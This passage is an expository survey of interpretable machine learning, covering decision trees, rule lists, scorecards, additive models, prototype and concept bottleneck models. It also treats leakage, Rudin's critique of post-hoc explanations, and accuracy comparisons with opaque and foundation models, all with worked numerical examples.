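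Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four tests in a row, Xin and colleagues put the number above 9 × 10²⁰. Their software avoids building most of them by working out the best score a half-built tree could still reach. Suppose the best complete tree so far scores 0.16, and a half-built tree has five leaves, some of them final. If the final leaves already misclassify 12 per cent of all cases, the score will be at least 0.17 (0.12 for those errors plus 0.05 for the five leaves), even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes. That is worse than 0.16, so the search can discard the tree and every extension of it. This minimum is higher when some cases have identical features but different outcomes, since any tree must get some of those wrong.

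A rule list is a tree with a single trunk. Rudin gives this example, which an exact solver called CORELS found in under a minute from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
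4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A judge can see that the first rule predicts an arrest for every man of that age, including those with no record, and may refuse to apply it. She can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so she has to weigh that herself. Rudin reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, leaves it out too, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

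### Point-scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few conditions and converts the total into an estimated risk. People have written such systems by hand for about a century. Rudin mentions a parole model from 1928 that counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The model was readable but still unfair, and anyone who saw its table of points could object to those two items.

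The table below is a made-up scorecard for the risk that a borrower will default, filled in for one applicant.

| Condition | Points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 | +2 |
| Uses more than half of available credit | +1 | +1 |
| Opened three or more accounts in the past six months | +1 | 0 |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 | 0 |
| Has had the same bank for ten years | −1 | −1 |
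| **Total** | | **2** |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20 per cent, the program refuses this applicant. A loan officer can check the refusal in under a minute. If the missed payment was the bank's own error, the total drops to 0 and the risk to 4.7 per cent, which reverses the decision. Removing the single point for credit use would also reverse it, by lowering the risk to 11.9 per cent. Correcting the answers about new accounts and current job could only raise the risk, so checking them can't reverse the refusal.

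Each point in this scorecard multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. A point has the same effect on the odds of arrest in a machine-learned scoring system that Rudin reproduces. A developer can make such a table by fitting ordinary weights and rounding them to whole numbers, but rounding can lose information. For example, three conditions with weights of 0.4 each all round to zero, although together they are worth 1.2 points. Exact methods search the possible whole-number tables directly, which takes far more computation.

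Short tables also make clerical mistakes less likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If 1 per cent of entries contain a typing error, as in Rudin's illustration, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 5 per cent of forms with five entries.

### Additive models and the asthma case

Points jump at fixed cut-offs, but many risks change gradually. A generalised additive model allows for this by learning a separate curve for each feature and adding up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe it as a linear model in which functions replace the fixed weights. A more flexible version also includes terms for pairs of features:

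score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is a surface showing how features i and j act together. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds. A person can plot every curve and surface, which makes the model decomposable even when it has too many terms to work through by hand. The number of pair terms has to be limited, however, because 50 features have 1,225 possible pairs.

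In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model of this kind that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. As Lipton recounts, it gave patients with asthma a lower risk, although doctors would expect a lung disease to raise it. The data did show fewer deaths among these patients, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

The prediction was accurate for past patients, but a hospital that used it to decide which new patients could wait would have withheld the treatment that had kept asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same extra care.

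The asthma term was one of 56, and doctors could see it on a plot and remove it by setting it to zero or redrawing its curve. Suppose the model starts from a baseline of −2.5 and, for one patient, adds 0.9 for age and 0.8 for fast breathing, then subtracts 0.5 for asthma. The score is −1.3, which corresponds to a 21 per cent risk of death. Without the asthma term, the score is −0.8 and the risk is 31 per cent. If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 25 per cent, this patient would be admitted only after the term is removed.

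Setting the asthma term to zero stops the model from counting the disease as protective, but the model still doesn't account for the risk that untreated asthma probably adds. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse than editing the term, because correlated features, such as an inhaler prescription, could then pick up the same effect and make it harder to notice. A better repair would add a feature for the care patients received, if the hospital recorded it.

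The plots also showed a sudden rise in risk at age 86 and a drop after 100. One guess is that doctors treat patients in their late eighties less aggressively and those past 100 more aggressively. The curves show what the model learned, but someone with outside knowledge has to explain why it learned a pattern and decide whether to keep it. That expert can also be wrong and might delete a real pattern.

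### Prototype models

None of these models works well on raw images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a person could attach a rule or a curve to. Prototype models classify by resemblance instead. The simplest version, nearest neighbours, finds the stored training cases most like the new one and takes a vote. Versions for images use a neural network to turn parts of a picture into lists of numbers, and compare them with a small set of stored parts, the prototypes, which come from training pictures. For each possible label,

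score = Σ (similarity to prototype × weight of prototype)

and the label with the highest score wins. Suppose a program for skin lesions has two prototypes for each label, with weights of 2 and 1. A new lesion has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the malignant ones, which gives 2.0, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the benign ones, which gives 1.5. The program calls it malignant, and the doctor can look at the new lesion next to the training picture that contributed most. If that picture shows a ruler or a hair instead of a lesion, she has found a fault that affects every case the prototype touches.

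Post-hoc methods can also produce similar-looking examples, but a separate program looks them up after the model has decided, whereas a prototype model uses the comparison to decide. The prototype model's weakness is that its similarity score comes from the network, so the doctor sees that two patches count as 90 per cent alike, but not whether they match in colour, texture or the lighting of the photograph.

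### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models express their intermediate step in words. The first stage, a neural network, predicts a set of named concepts from the image. The second stage predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for two tasks. One graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The main drawback is that the training images need labels for every concept, although the trained model predicts the concepts itself when in use.

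The two stages can learn in three ways:

- Independent training teaches the second stage from the true concepts in the training data, separately from the first stage.
- Sequential training finishes the first stage, then teaches the second stage from the concepts that the first stage predicts, mistakes included.
- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise outcome error + λ × concept error.

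In joint training, a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network whose "concepts" can be anything that helps predict the outcome.

The bottleneck allows intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept and the second stage recalculates the outcome. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the second stage is

grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

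and the first stage gives a certain X-ray 2 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The predicted grade is 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.1. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, so she changes that concept to 0, and the grade falls to 1.3. She has used her knowledge of one detail without having to judge the whole knee, and the correction affects this patient only. If 1.3 still looks wrong to her, the fault must lie in the narrowing score or in the second stage.

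Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true concept values from the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts in a fixed order reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Nobody tested whether a working radiologist would spot the wrong concepts or supply equally good values.

The training method affected how well corrections worked. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best once all ten concepts had been corrected, presumably because its second stage had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse after correction. Corrections were also less effective when the second stage was replaced with a simple weighted sum, like the one above, which is a drawback for oversight because the weighted sum is the version a person can read. Koh and colleagues could not explain this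 result.

In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the second stage took raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, so the team had to convert a correction such as "the wing is not red" into a very low or very high score from the training data. Corrections worked better in a joint model whose second stage took probabilities, but without corrections its error rate was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint model that took raw scores.

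An intervention changes the model's calculation, but the result does not show what would happen if the concept changed in the patient. Swelling, for example, may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can then make the model's grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the knee.

### How a readable model can mislead

When features are correlated, the weight a model gives one feature depends partly on which others it includes, so a reader may mistake the weight for that feature's effect alone. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and similar features.

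| Got flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people get flu less often, but older people are more likely to be vaccinated and to get flu. A model that predicts flu without using age gives vaccination a positive weight, while a model that includes age gives it a negative weight. Each weight shows how its model makes predictions, but a reader who takes the positive weight as medical advice will avoid the vaccine.

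When two features are nearly identical, their weights can become arbitrary. If a model includes income figures from two sources that almost always agree, weights of 1 and 0 give practically the same predictions as weights of 3 and −2. An overseer who sees −2 next to "income" may think the model penalises high earners.

The scores in a concept bottleneck can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, a problem called **leakage**. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. The name of a basketball team on someone's shirt helps with that task but is not among the concepts, so the model encodes it in the score for "young". This is possible because a person reads both 0.91 and 0.97 as "yes", but the second stage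 can treat them differently.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues use the concepts that should be least informative. They rank the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the outcome, and train two simple classifiers on the first concept alone, then on the first two, and so on. One classifier gets the true concept values and the other gets the model's predicted values. If the predicted values do better, they must contain something extra. With performance measured by F₁, a score from 0 to 1 that balances misses against false alarms,

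leakage = average of max(F₁ with predicted concepts − F₁ with true concepts, 0) / (1 − average F₁ with true concepts)

so 0 means no detectable leakage and 1 means the most possible. Ordinary concept bottleneck models, trained on concept labels from people, scored 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-drawn shapes and 0.41 on celebrities.

On the shapes, the model leaked even though it scored 0.99 out of 1 for concept accuracy. Leakage is also hard to detect from performance, because the extra information often improves the predictions. It can become apparent when someone intervenes. Correcting "young" also overwrites any other information in that score, so the outcome may change for a reason that the overseer can't see. Something like this may explain why Koh and colleagues' joint model with a small λ got worse after correction. Debole and colleagues add that leakage may not always be harmful,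 and cite work in which it made models more robust to interventions.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some developers use a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, to do it. Debole and colleagues tested three such designs and a simple one of their own. On the shapes, one reached an F₁ of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of the model with human concept labels, but its concept accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.99. On the celebrity photographs, it beat the model with human labels at the main task, 0.99 to 0.95, again with much less accurate concepts. A user who checked only the final answers would have preferred it, even though its explanations mentioned neckties in pictures where nobody wore one.

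The quality of the automatic labels varied widely with the images. The best labeller agreed closely with people on birds, with precision and recall of at least 90 per cent, but on the shapes the best precision was about 32 per cent. The team suggests that the drawings of shapes were too unlike the photographs in the labellers' training data. Larger models might do better, but the team did not test most of them because they needed too much computing power.

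Human labels can also cause a mismatch. The attribute labels in the bird dataset were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority value for each species. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network can do well on those labels by recognising a crow and giving "black wings" a high score, even when a branch hides the wings. It is then inferring the concept from the species, although the model's structure suggests the reverse.

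Checking the concepts against fresh human labels would expose badly inaccurate concepts, but not leakage. It also helps to test interventions by correcting concepts in cases with known outcomes and seeing whether the predictions improve.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions where they can, rather than use opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Her central point is that an explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model on every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

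An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model that fits the effect of age badly could attribute part of that effect to race. The COMPAS formula is secret, so it may still depend on race, but the linear model is weak evidence that it does.

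Some explanations show where a network found its evidence but not why that evidence supports the label. Rudin shows two heat maps for a picture of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so a person cannot tell from them why the highlighted areas should indicate a dog or a flute.

Koh and colleagues' results support her on a related point. When they used probes to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network after training, the probes got 9 per cent of concept values wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. Even if the probes had been accurate, a person could not have intervened, because nobody knows how to change one concept inside an ordinary network without affecting the rest.

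The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a simplified copy of the whole model, but some narrower explanations are exact. For example, anyone with access to the model can test the statement "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" by running the model again. Rudin accepts that such statements exist but objects that they are not enough, partly because they don't help a judge or a loan officer combine the score with facts outside the database. She also concedes that a rough explanation can reveal a serious fault. When researchers found that a network for chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" printed on the images, she wrote that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

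### Replies to Rudin

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (*No silver bullet*, 2023) challenge the idea that a simple model needs no further explanation. They define a good reason for a prediction as a set of feature values that guarantees that prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. In one small decision tree for noughts and crosses, the path to a prediction tests five features, but the values of two of them guarantee the prediction whatever the other three are. They doubt that most people would notice this from looking at the tree.

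Rule lists can be more misleading, because each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not. Suppose a list reads "if the patient takes insulin, refer; otherwise, if the patient is under 40, discharge; otherwise, refer". The second rule discharges a 35-year-old who does not take insulin, and it mentions only his age. But his age was not a sufficient reason, because the list would have referred him if he took insulin. In a long list, the full reason may involve many earlier rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that just deciding whether *any* change to the inputs would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

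They count it as an important argument for trees and rule lists that software can usually compute exact, minimal reasons for these models quickly, and they don't conclude that developers should go back to opaque models. Their standard is also stricter than many overseers need. For example, a loan officer can check without a minimal proof whether a mistaken entry affected the result of a five-line scorecard.

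Leakage is a more serious difficulty for Rudin's position, because it affects the kind of model that would extend her proposal to images. She says interpretable models provide explanations faithful to what they compute. That is true of the whole calculation in a scorecard, but only of the last step in a concept bottleneck or prototype model, because the network that produces the concept or similarity scores is as opaque as any other. Her argument is therefore strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records and credit histories, and weaker for scans and photographs.

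Other critics accept that interpretable models are easier to check but deny that they are always good enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that such models cannot solve many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A patient would have reason to agree if the opaque model saved more lives. But outcomes depend on the doctor and the model together, so a model that is slightly less accurate on its own might lead to better outcomes if the doctor can catch its mistakes.

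Rudin suggests something narrower than her title implies, a ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Watson and colleagues' doctors could accept that rule, since it would never force them to use worse predictions. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often an equally good interpretable model exists, and Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem without one. She also suggests a weaker rule that would help settle this question by requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

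## How much predictive accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Researchers disagree about whether an interpretable model usually gives up any accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two sides: one argues that accuracy falls as explainability rises, which favours opaque models, and the other argues that this trade-off is uncommon in practice. How often Rudin's proposed ban would apply depends on which side is right.

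### Training data and new cases

A large enough neural network can imitate any rule list or decision tree. Whenever a large class of models contains a smaller one,

lowest training error in the large class ≤ lowest training error in the small class

because the small class's best model is also available in the large class. A restriction can therefore never improve the best possible fit to the training data. New cases are different, because there

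error on new cases = error of the best model in the class + extra error from choosing a model with limited data

The best model in a larger class tends to be more accurate, but the trained model tends to fall further short of it, because more models in the class fit the training data by luck. Suppose the best possible scorecard for some loans is wrong 11 per cent of the time and the best possible network 9 per cent. With 500 past loans to learn from, the trained scorecard might be 1 percentage point worse than the best possible one and the trained network 4 points worse, so the scorecard would have the lower error rate, 12 per cent against 13. With 50,000 loans, the gaps might be 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the network would have the lower error rate, 9.5 per cent against 11.1.

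The dispute is about how often, and by how much, the opaque model predicts new cases better with the data people actually have. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. If predictive power means the improvement over always guessing the most common outcome, the remaining 10 per cent can still matter. For example, if guessing is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the complex model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a simple model with 90 per cent of the improvement is wrong 12 per cent of the time.

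### A trillion trees for one dataset

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a good simple model often exists. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that many different models can explain the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class that come within a chosen margin of the best one. For decision trees, Xin and colleagues include a tree if

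objective of the tree ≤ (1 + ε) × objective of the best tree

where the objective is again training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.01, a four-leaf tree scored 0.16 and a nine-leaf tree 0.18. If the four-leaf tree is the best one and ε is 0.15, the limit is 0.184, so the nine-leaf tree gets in. So does a two-leaf tree with 16 per cent error, which also scores 0.18.

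These sets can be enormous. Xin and colleagues report about 10¹² trees on the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent. The argument for simple models is that if this many models are nearly as good as the best, and simple models are spread widely among all possible models, at least one of the good models is probably simple.

Noisy labels strengthen the argument, because they shrink the measured differences between models. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, a model with true error e has

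measured error = η + e × (1 − 2η)

A model with a true error of 10 per cent makes twice as many mistakes as one with a true error of 5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, their measured errors are 26 and 23 per cent, so the worse model's measured error is within 15 per cent of the better one's.

The simpler model's true loss of accuracy depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, the simpler model still makes five more mistakes per hundred cases, but the bad records make the difference look like three. If the outcomes themselves are partly luck, as when a careful borrower loses her job and defaults, the two models will actually be wrong about 23 and 26 per cent of the time, and the simpler one gives up only three points of accuracy.

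The COMPAS figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 10¹² models are sparse decision trees. It shows that many trees do about as well as the best tree, but not how the best tree compares with a network. The margin for counting a tree is also generous. If the best tree scored 0.35, a tree of the same size could be counted with five percentage points more error. Xin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others showing that a large Rashomon set can contain interpretable models, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular set does. The argument looks weakest for images, where a short rule about individual pixels is unlikely to come close to the accuracy of a good network.

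The set is more useful once a developer has settled on trees. If a judge objects to a rule about young men, the developer can search the set for a tree that predicts nearly as well without it. Xin and colleagues also compute each feature's lowest and highest importance across the set. If a feature's minimum is high, every good tree relies on it. This range is a useful warning for anyone reading a single tree, because other trees that predict about as well may give quite different reasons for the same decision.

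### Interpretable methods compared with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports the largest recent test of interpretable methods, on 216 real tabular datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues ran nine methods on 137 regression problems, where the model predicts a number, and seven on 79 problems with two possible labels. That makes 16 methods in all, counting those used on both kinds of problem twice.

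The ranking was clear in regression. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best. EBMs are additive models like the one in the asthma case, with curves that the software builds up in many small steps. Decision trees did worse, and plain linear models did worst. Characteristics of a dataset, such as how close it is to linear, also helped predict which method would do best.

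In classification, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped, and dataset characteristics did not reliably indicate which method to choose. A hospital that prefers a short tree to a set of curves may lose no accuracy by choosing it, but it has to try both on its own data to find out.

Methods that search explicitly for small models also took much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The extra computing time falls on the developer and is usually minor compared with a reviewer's hours. But each method was limited to a single processor core and a fixed amount of time, so the slowest methods might have scored slightly better with more cores or time.

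None of the 16 methods was opaque, so the study can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focuses on additive models, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### The gap to tabular foundation models

Opaque models have improved recently. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many or all of them artificial. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one such model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification problems. The table below gives average accuracies. CatBoost, the other opaque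 method in the table, adds up the results of many decision trees.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression (interpretable) | EBM (interpretable) | CatBoost (opaque) | TabICLv2 (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

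On average, weighted by the number of datasets, the EBM was about 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2. The claim that additive models lose little accuracy is therefore fairly well supported in the comparison with CatBoost, and less so with the newer TabICLv2. In regression the EBM was further behind. On 119 datasets its typical error was 0.60 times the spread of the true values, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

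Results vary a lot around these averages, and the EBM may well lose nothing on some problems. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every training set to 1,600 rows. A bank with a million past loans could see a larger or smaller gap, since more data helps some methods more than others. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, moving to additive models and then to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

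### Readable predictions from an opaque model

Some researchers try to close the gap by letting a foundation model help to build a simpler prediction. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep the network's internal representation of each case but replace its last step with a weighted average:

prediction = Σ weight of training case × label of training case

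The weights add up to 1, and training cases that the network represents as similar to the new one get more weight. If five past borrowers each get a weight of 0.2 and three of them defaulted, the estimated risk is 60 per cent, and a loan officer can look up all five.

On 55 datasets, the best versions were right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the original foundation model. But a typical prediction in these versions drew on the equivalent of about 29 per cent of the training cases, or 290 people in a dataset of 1,000, which is too many for a loan officer to read. With exactly five cases per prediction, accuracy fell to 81.3 per cent. Averaging itself therefore caused very little of the loss, most of which came from limiting the average to few enough cases for a person to check.

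Eisenberg and colleagues found a larger gap for the same method, which scored nearly five points below TabICLv2 on the CC-18 collection. TabICLv2 is newer than the model Miftachov and colleagues built on. An interpretable method tied to one network can fall behind simply because a newer network is released.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose their own method, TICL³, which gives a linear equation for each case:

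1. Fit one linear equation to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset.
2. For a new case, find up to 400 training cases that the foundation model represents as most similar.
3. Fit a second linear equation to the errors that the first one makes on those cases.
4. Add the two equations, and use the sum to make the prediction.

The interpretable model was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. An overseer can see how much each feature added to the score but not how the features affected the choice of similar cases, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result. A small change to the case can also change which similar cases are chosen and sharply alter the explanation.

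On ten datasets, the shared equation alone was right 76.1 per cent of the time, and adding local corrections, which change from case to case, raised this to 89.9 per cent. An auditor could read the shared equation before anyone used the system, but not the thousands of corrections it would later make.

The label "interpretable" does not guarantee a useful explanation. A faster variant, which combines equations fitted in advance, was within half a point of the main version's accuracy on all four collections. But for 44 per cent of real cases, every weight in its explanation was zero, so the overseer had nothing to check.

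### Bottlenecks on birds and knees

Early concept bottleneck models for images clearly gave up accuracy, and ordinary networks overtook them. Koh and colleagues revisited the question in 2020 by building bottlenecks into modern networks. The table gives their results before any corrections. The error for knees is the typical distance between the predicted grade and the true grade.

| | Birds, wrong species | Knee X-rays, error in grade |
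|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network. Two versions were slightly better, but the difference of 0.02 of a grade would hardly matter to a patient. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

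The second row is arguably the fairer comparison, because the bottleneck models were trained on concept labels that the ordinary network didn't have. A network trained on the same labels, but not required to predict from the concepts alone, was 3.7 points better on birds than the best bottleneck. On the X-rays it did about as well as the bottlenecks. The extra labels clearly helped there, since a bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it.

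The ordinary network's advantage on birds reversed when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent, presumably because many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it is less closely tied to one background. The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to help. Still, a network that is 2.4 points more accurate in an ordinary test can be 14.5 points less accurate when conditions change, which is when an overseer most needs it to be reliable.

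### Why a bottleneck can help

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which both models are linear. Excess error is how far a model's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training cases grows,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the outcome. For k = 10, d = 100 and σ_Y² = 1, the bound depends on the concept noise as follows.

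| Concept noise (variance) | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.1 × 1 + 1) / (1 + 1) | 0.55 |
| 10 | (0.1 × 1 + 10) / (1 + 10) | 0.92 |

The ordinary model learns 100 weights from outcomes that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model learns only 10 weights from those outcomes. Its other stage still has to learn how all 100 inputs relate to the concepts, but it learns this from concept labels, so the bottleneck's advantage is large when those labels are clean and almost disappears when they are very noisy.

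The ratio of 0.18 applies only to the excess error, the error beyond the noise that neither model can predict. With 10,000 training cases and a concept noise of 0.1, that noise accounts for 1.1 of each model's total error, which is about 1.111 for the ordinary model and 1.102 for the bottleneck. With 200 cases, and inputs with a variance of 1, the formulas behind the bound give total errors of about 2.2 and 1.25, so the bottleneck helps mostly when there is little training data.

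The result assumes that the inputs are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, that every relation is linear with constant noise, and that the weights linking inputs to concepts have a convenient form. It also assumes that the two stages of the bottleneck learn from separate datasets, each as large as the ordinary model's single dataset. The most important assumption is that the outcome depends on the inputs only through the listed concepts. Since k can't exceed d here, the bound is never above 1, so under these assumptions a bottleneck can't do worse than the ordinary model in the long run. When a bottleneck loses accuracy in practice, a missing concept is one of the first causes to suspect.

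### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A missing concept is hard to study with real images, because nobody knows the full list of concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of the 123 papers on concept models since 2020 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. They therefore made artificial images of robots, using a known rule about body parts to divide the robots into two types. The program that draws the robots records every true concept.

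An ordinary network classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly. The researchers then trained one bottleneck model on the seven concepts in the rule, and another on concepts that people might list after seeing a sample of robots. That sample contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, so the second list had no concept for the other four. A simulated person, who was either always right or right 80 per cent of the time, could correct both models.

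| Concepts | Person's accuracy | No corrections | Up to one correction per robot | No limit on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete | 80% | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete | 100% | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete | 80% | 77.6% | 81.8% | 80.5% |

With incomplete concepts, even unlimited perfect corrections left the model about two points below the ordinary network. Forty per cent of the test robots had a kind of foot that was missing from the list of concepts, so a person who saw that a foot was pointed could not enter that as a correction. After all the corrections, the model's predictions were correct for 77 per cent of these robots and 92 per cent of the others.

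The obvious remedy is to let the model also use information that the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues suggest connecting the image directly to the outcome, but they warn that a person could then no longer correct one concept cleanly, because the direct connection might carry the same information. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three newer designs that pass on more than the named concepts. One of them, CEM, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. With the incomplete list of concepts, its accuracy was 85.8 per cent before corrections, eight points above the standard bottleneck, but perfect corrections raised it only to about 88 per cent. None of the three designs beat the ordinary network.

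Using software to label the concepts gave worse results. In one version, where a vision-language model supplied the labels, the bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9 per cent before corrections to 53.6 per cent after unlimited correct ones. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the fall to leakage, meaning that the model had been using extra information in the scores, which the corrections removed.

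Robots described by features such as head and foot shape are much simpler than patients, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the accuracies they report may be higher than a model would reach on real data. The mechanism should carry over to medicine better than the accuracy figures. For example, a medical model without a concept for a rare symptom will have the same trouble with patients who have it.

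### What a lost point costs when a person can correct the model

In the robot experiment, whether the ordinary network or the complete bottleneck was more accurate depended on how many corrections the bottleneck received and how reliable they were. The ordinary network led by 3.5 points when there were no corrections, but the bottleneck led by 4 points with a perfect corrector. With a corrector who was right 80 per cent of the time, the bottleneck was slightly ahead after one correction per robot but fell behind when corrections were unlimited, presumably because the later ones replaced concept values that the model had already got right.

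Choosing a model only by its accuracy before human corrections can therefore remove the gains those corrections would have brought. In the robot experiment, the concept detector did no better than chance at recognising whether a robot had knees. When Skirzyński and colleagues constrained the model to ignore knees, its accuracy before corrections rose. But knees were also the concept that people most needed to correct. Corrections added only 1 to 2 points to the constrained model's accuracy, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

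These comparisons slightly favor the bottleneck model, because only the bottleneck model gets human help. That is reasonable for the robots, since a person can see the parts but can't easily tell the type. But a radiologist can grade a whole knee herself, so in medicine the bottleneck model should be compared with an opaque network whose grades she can also overrule.

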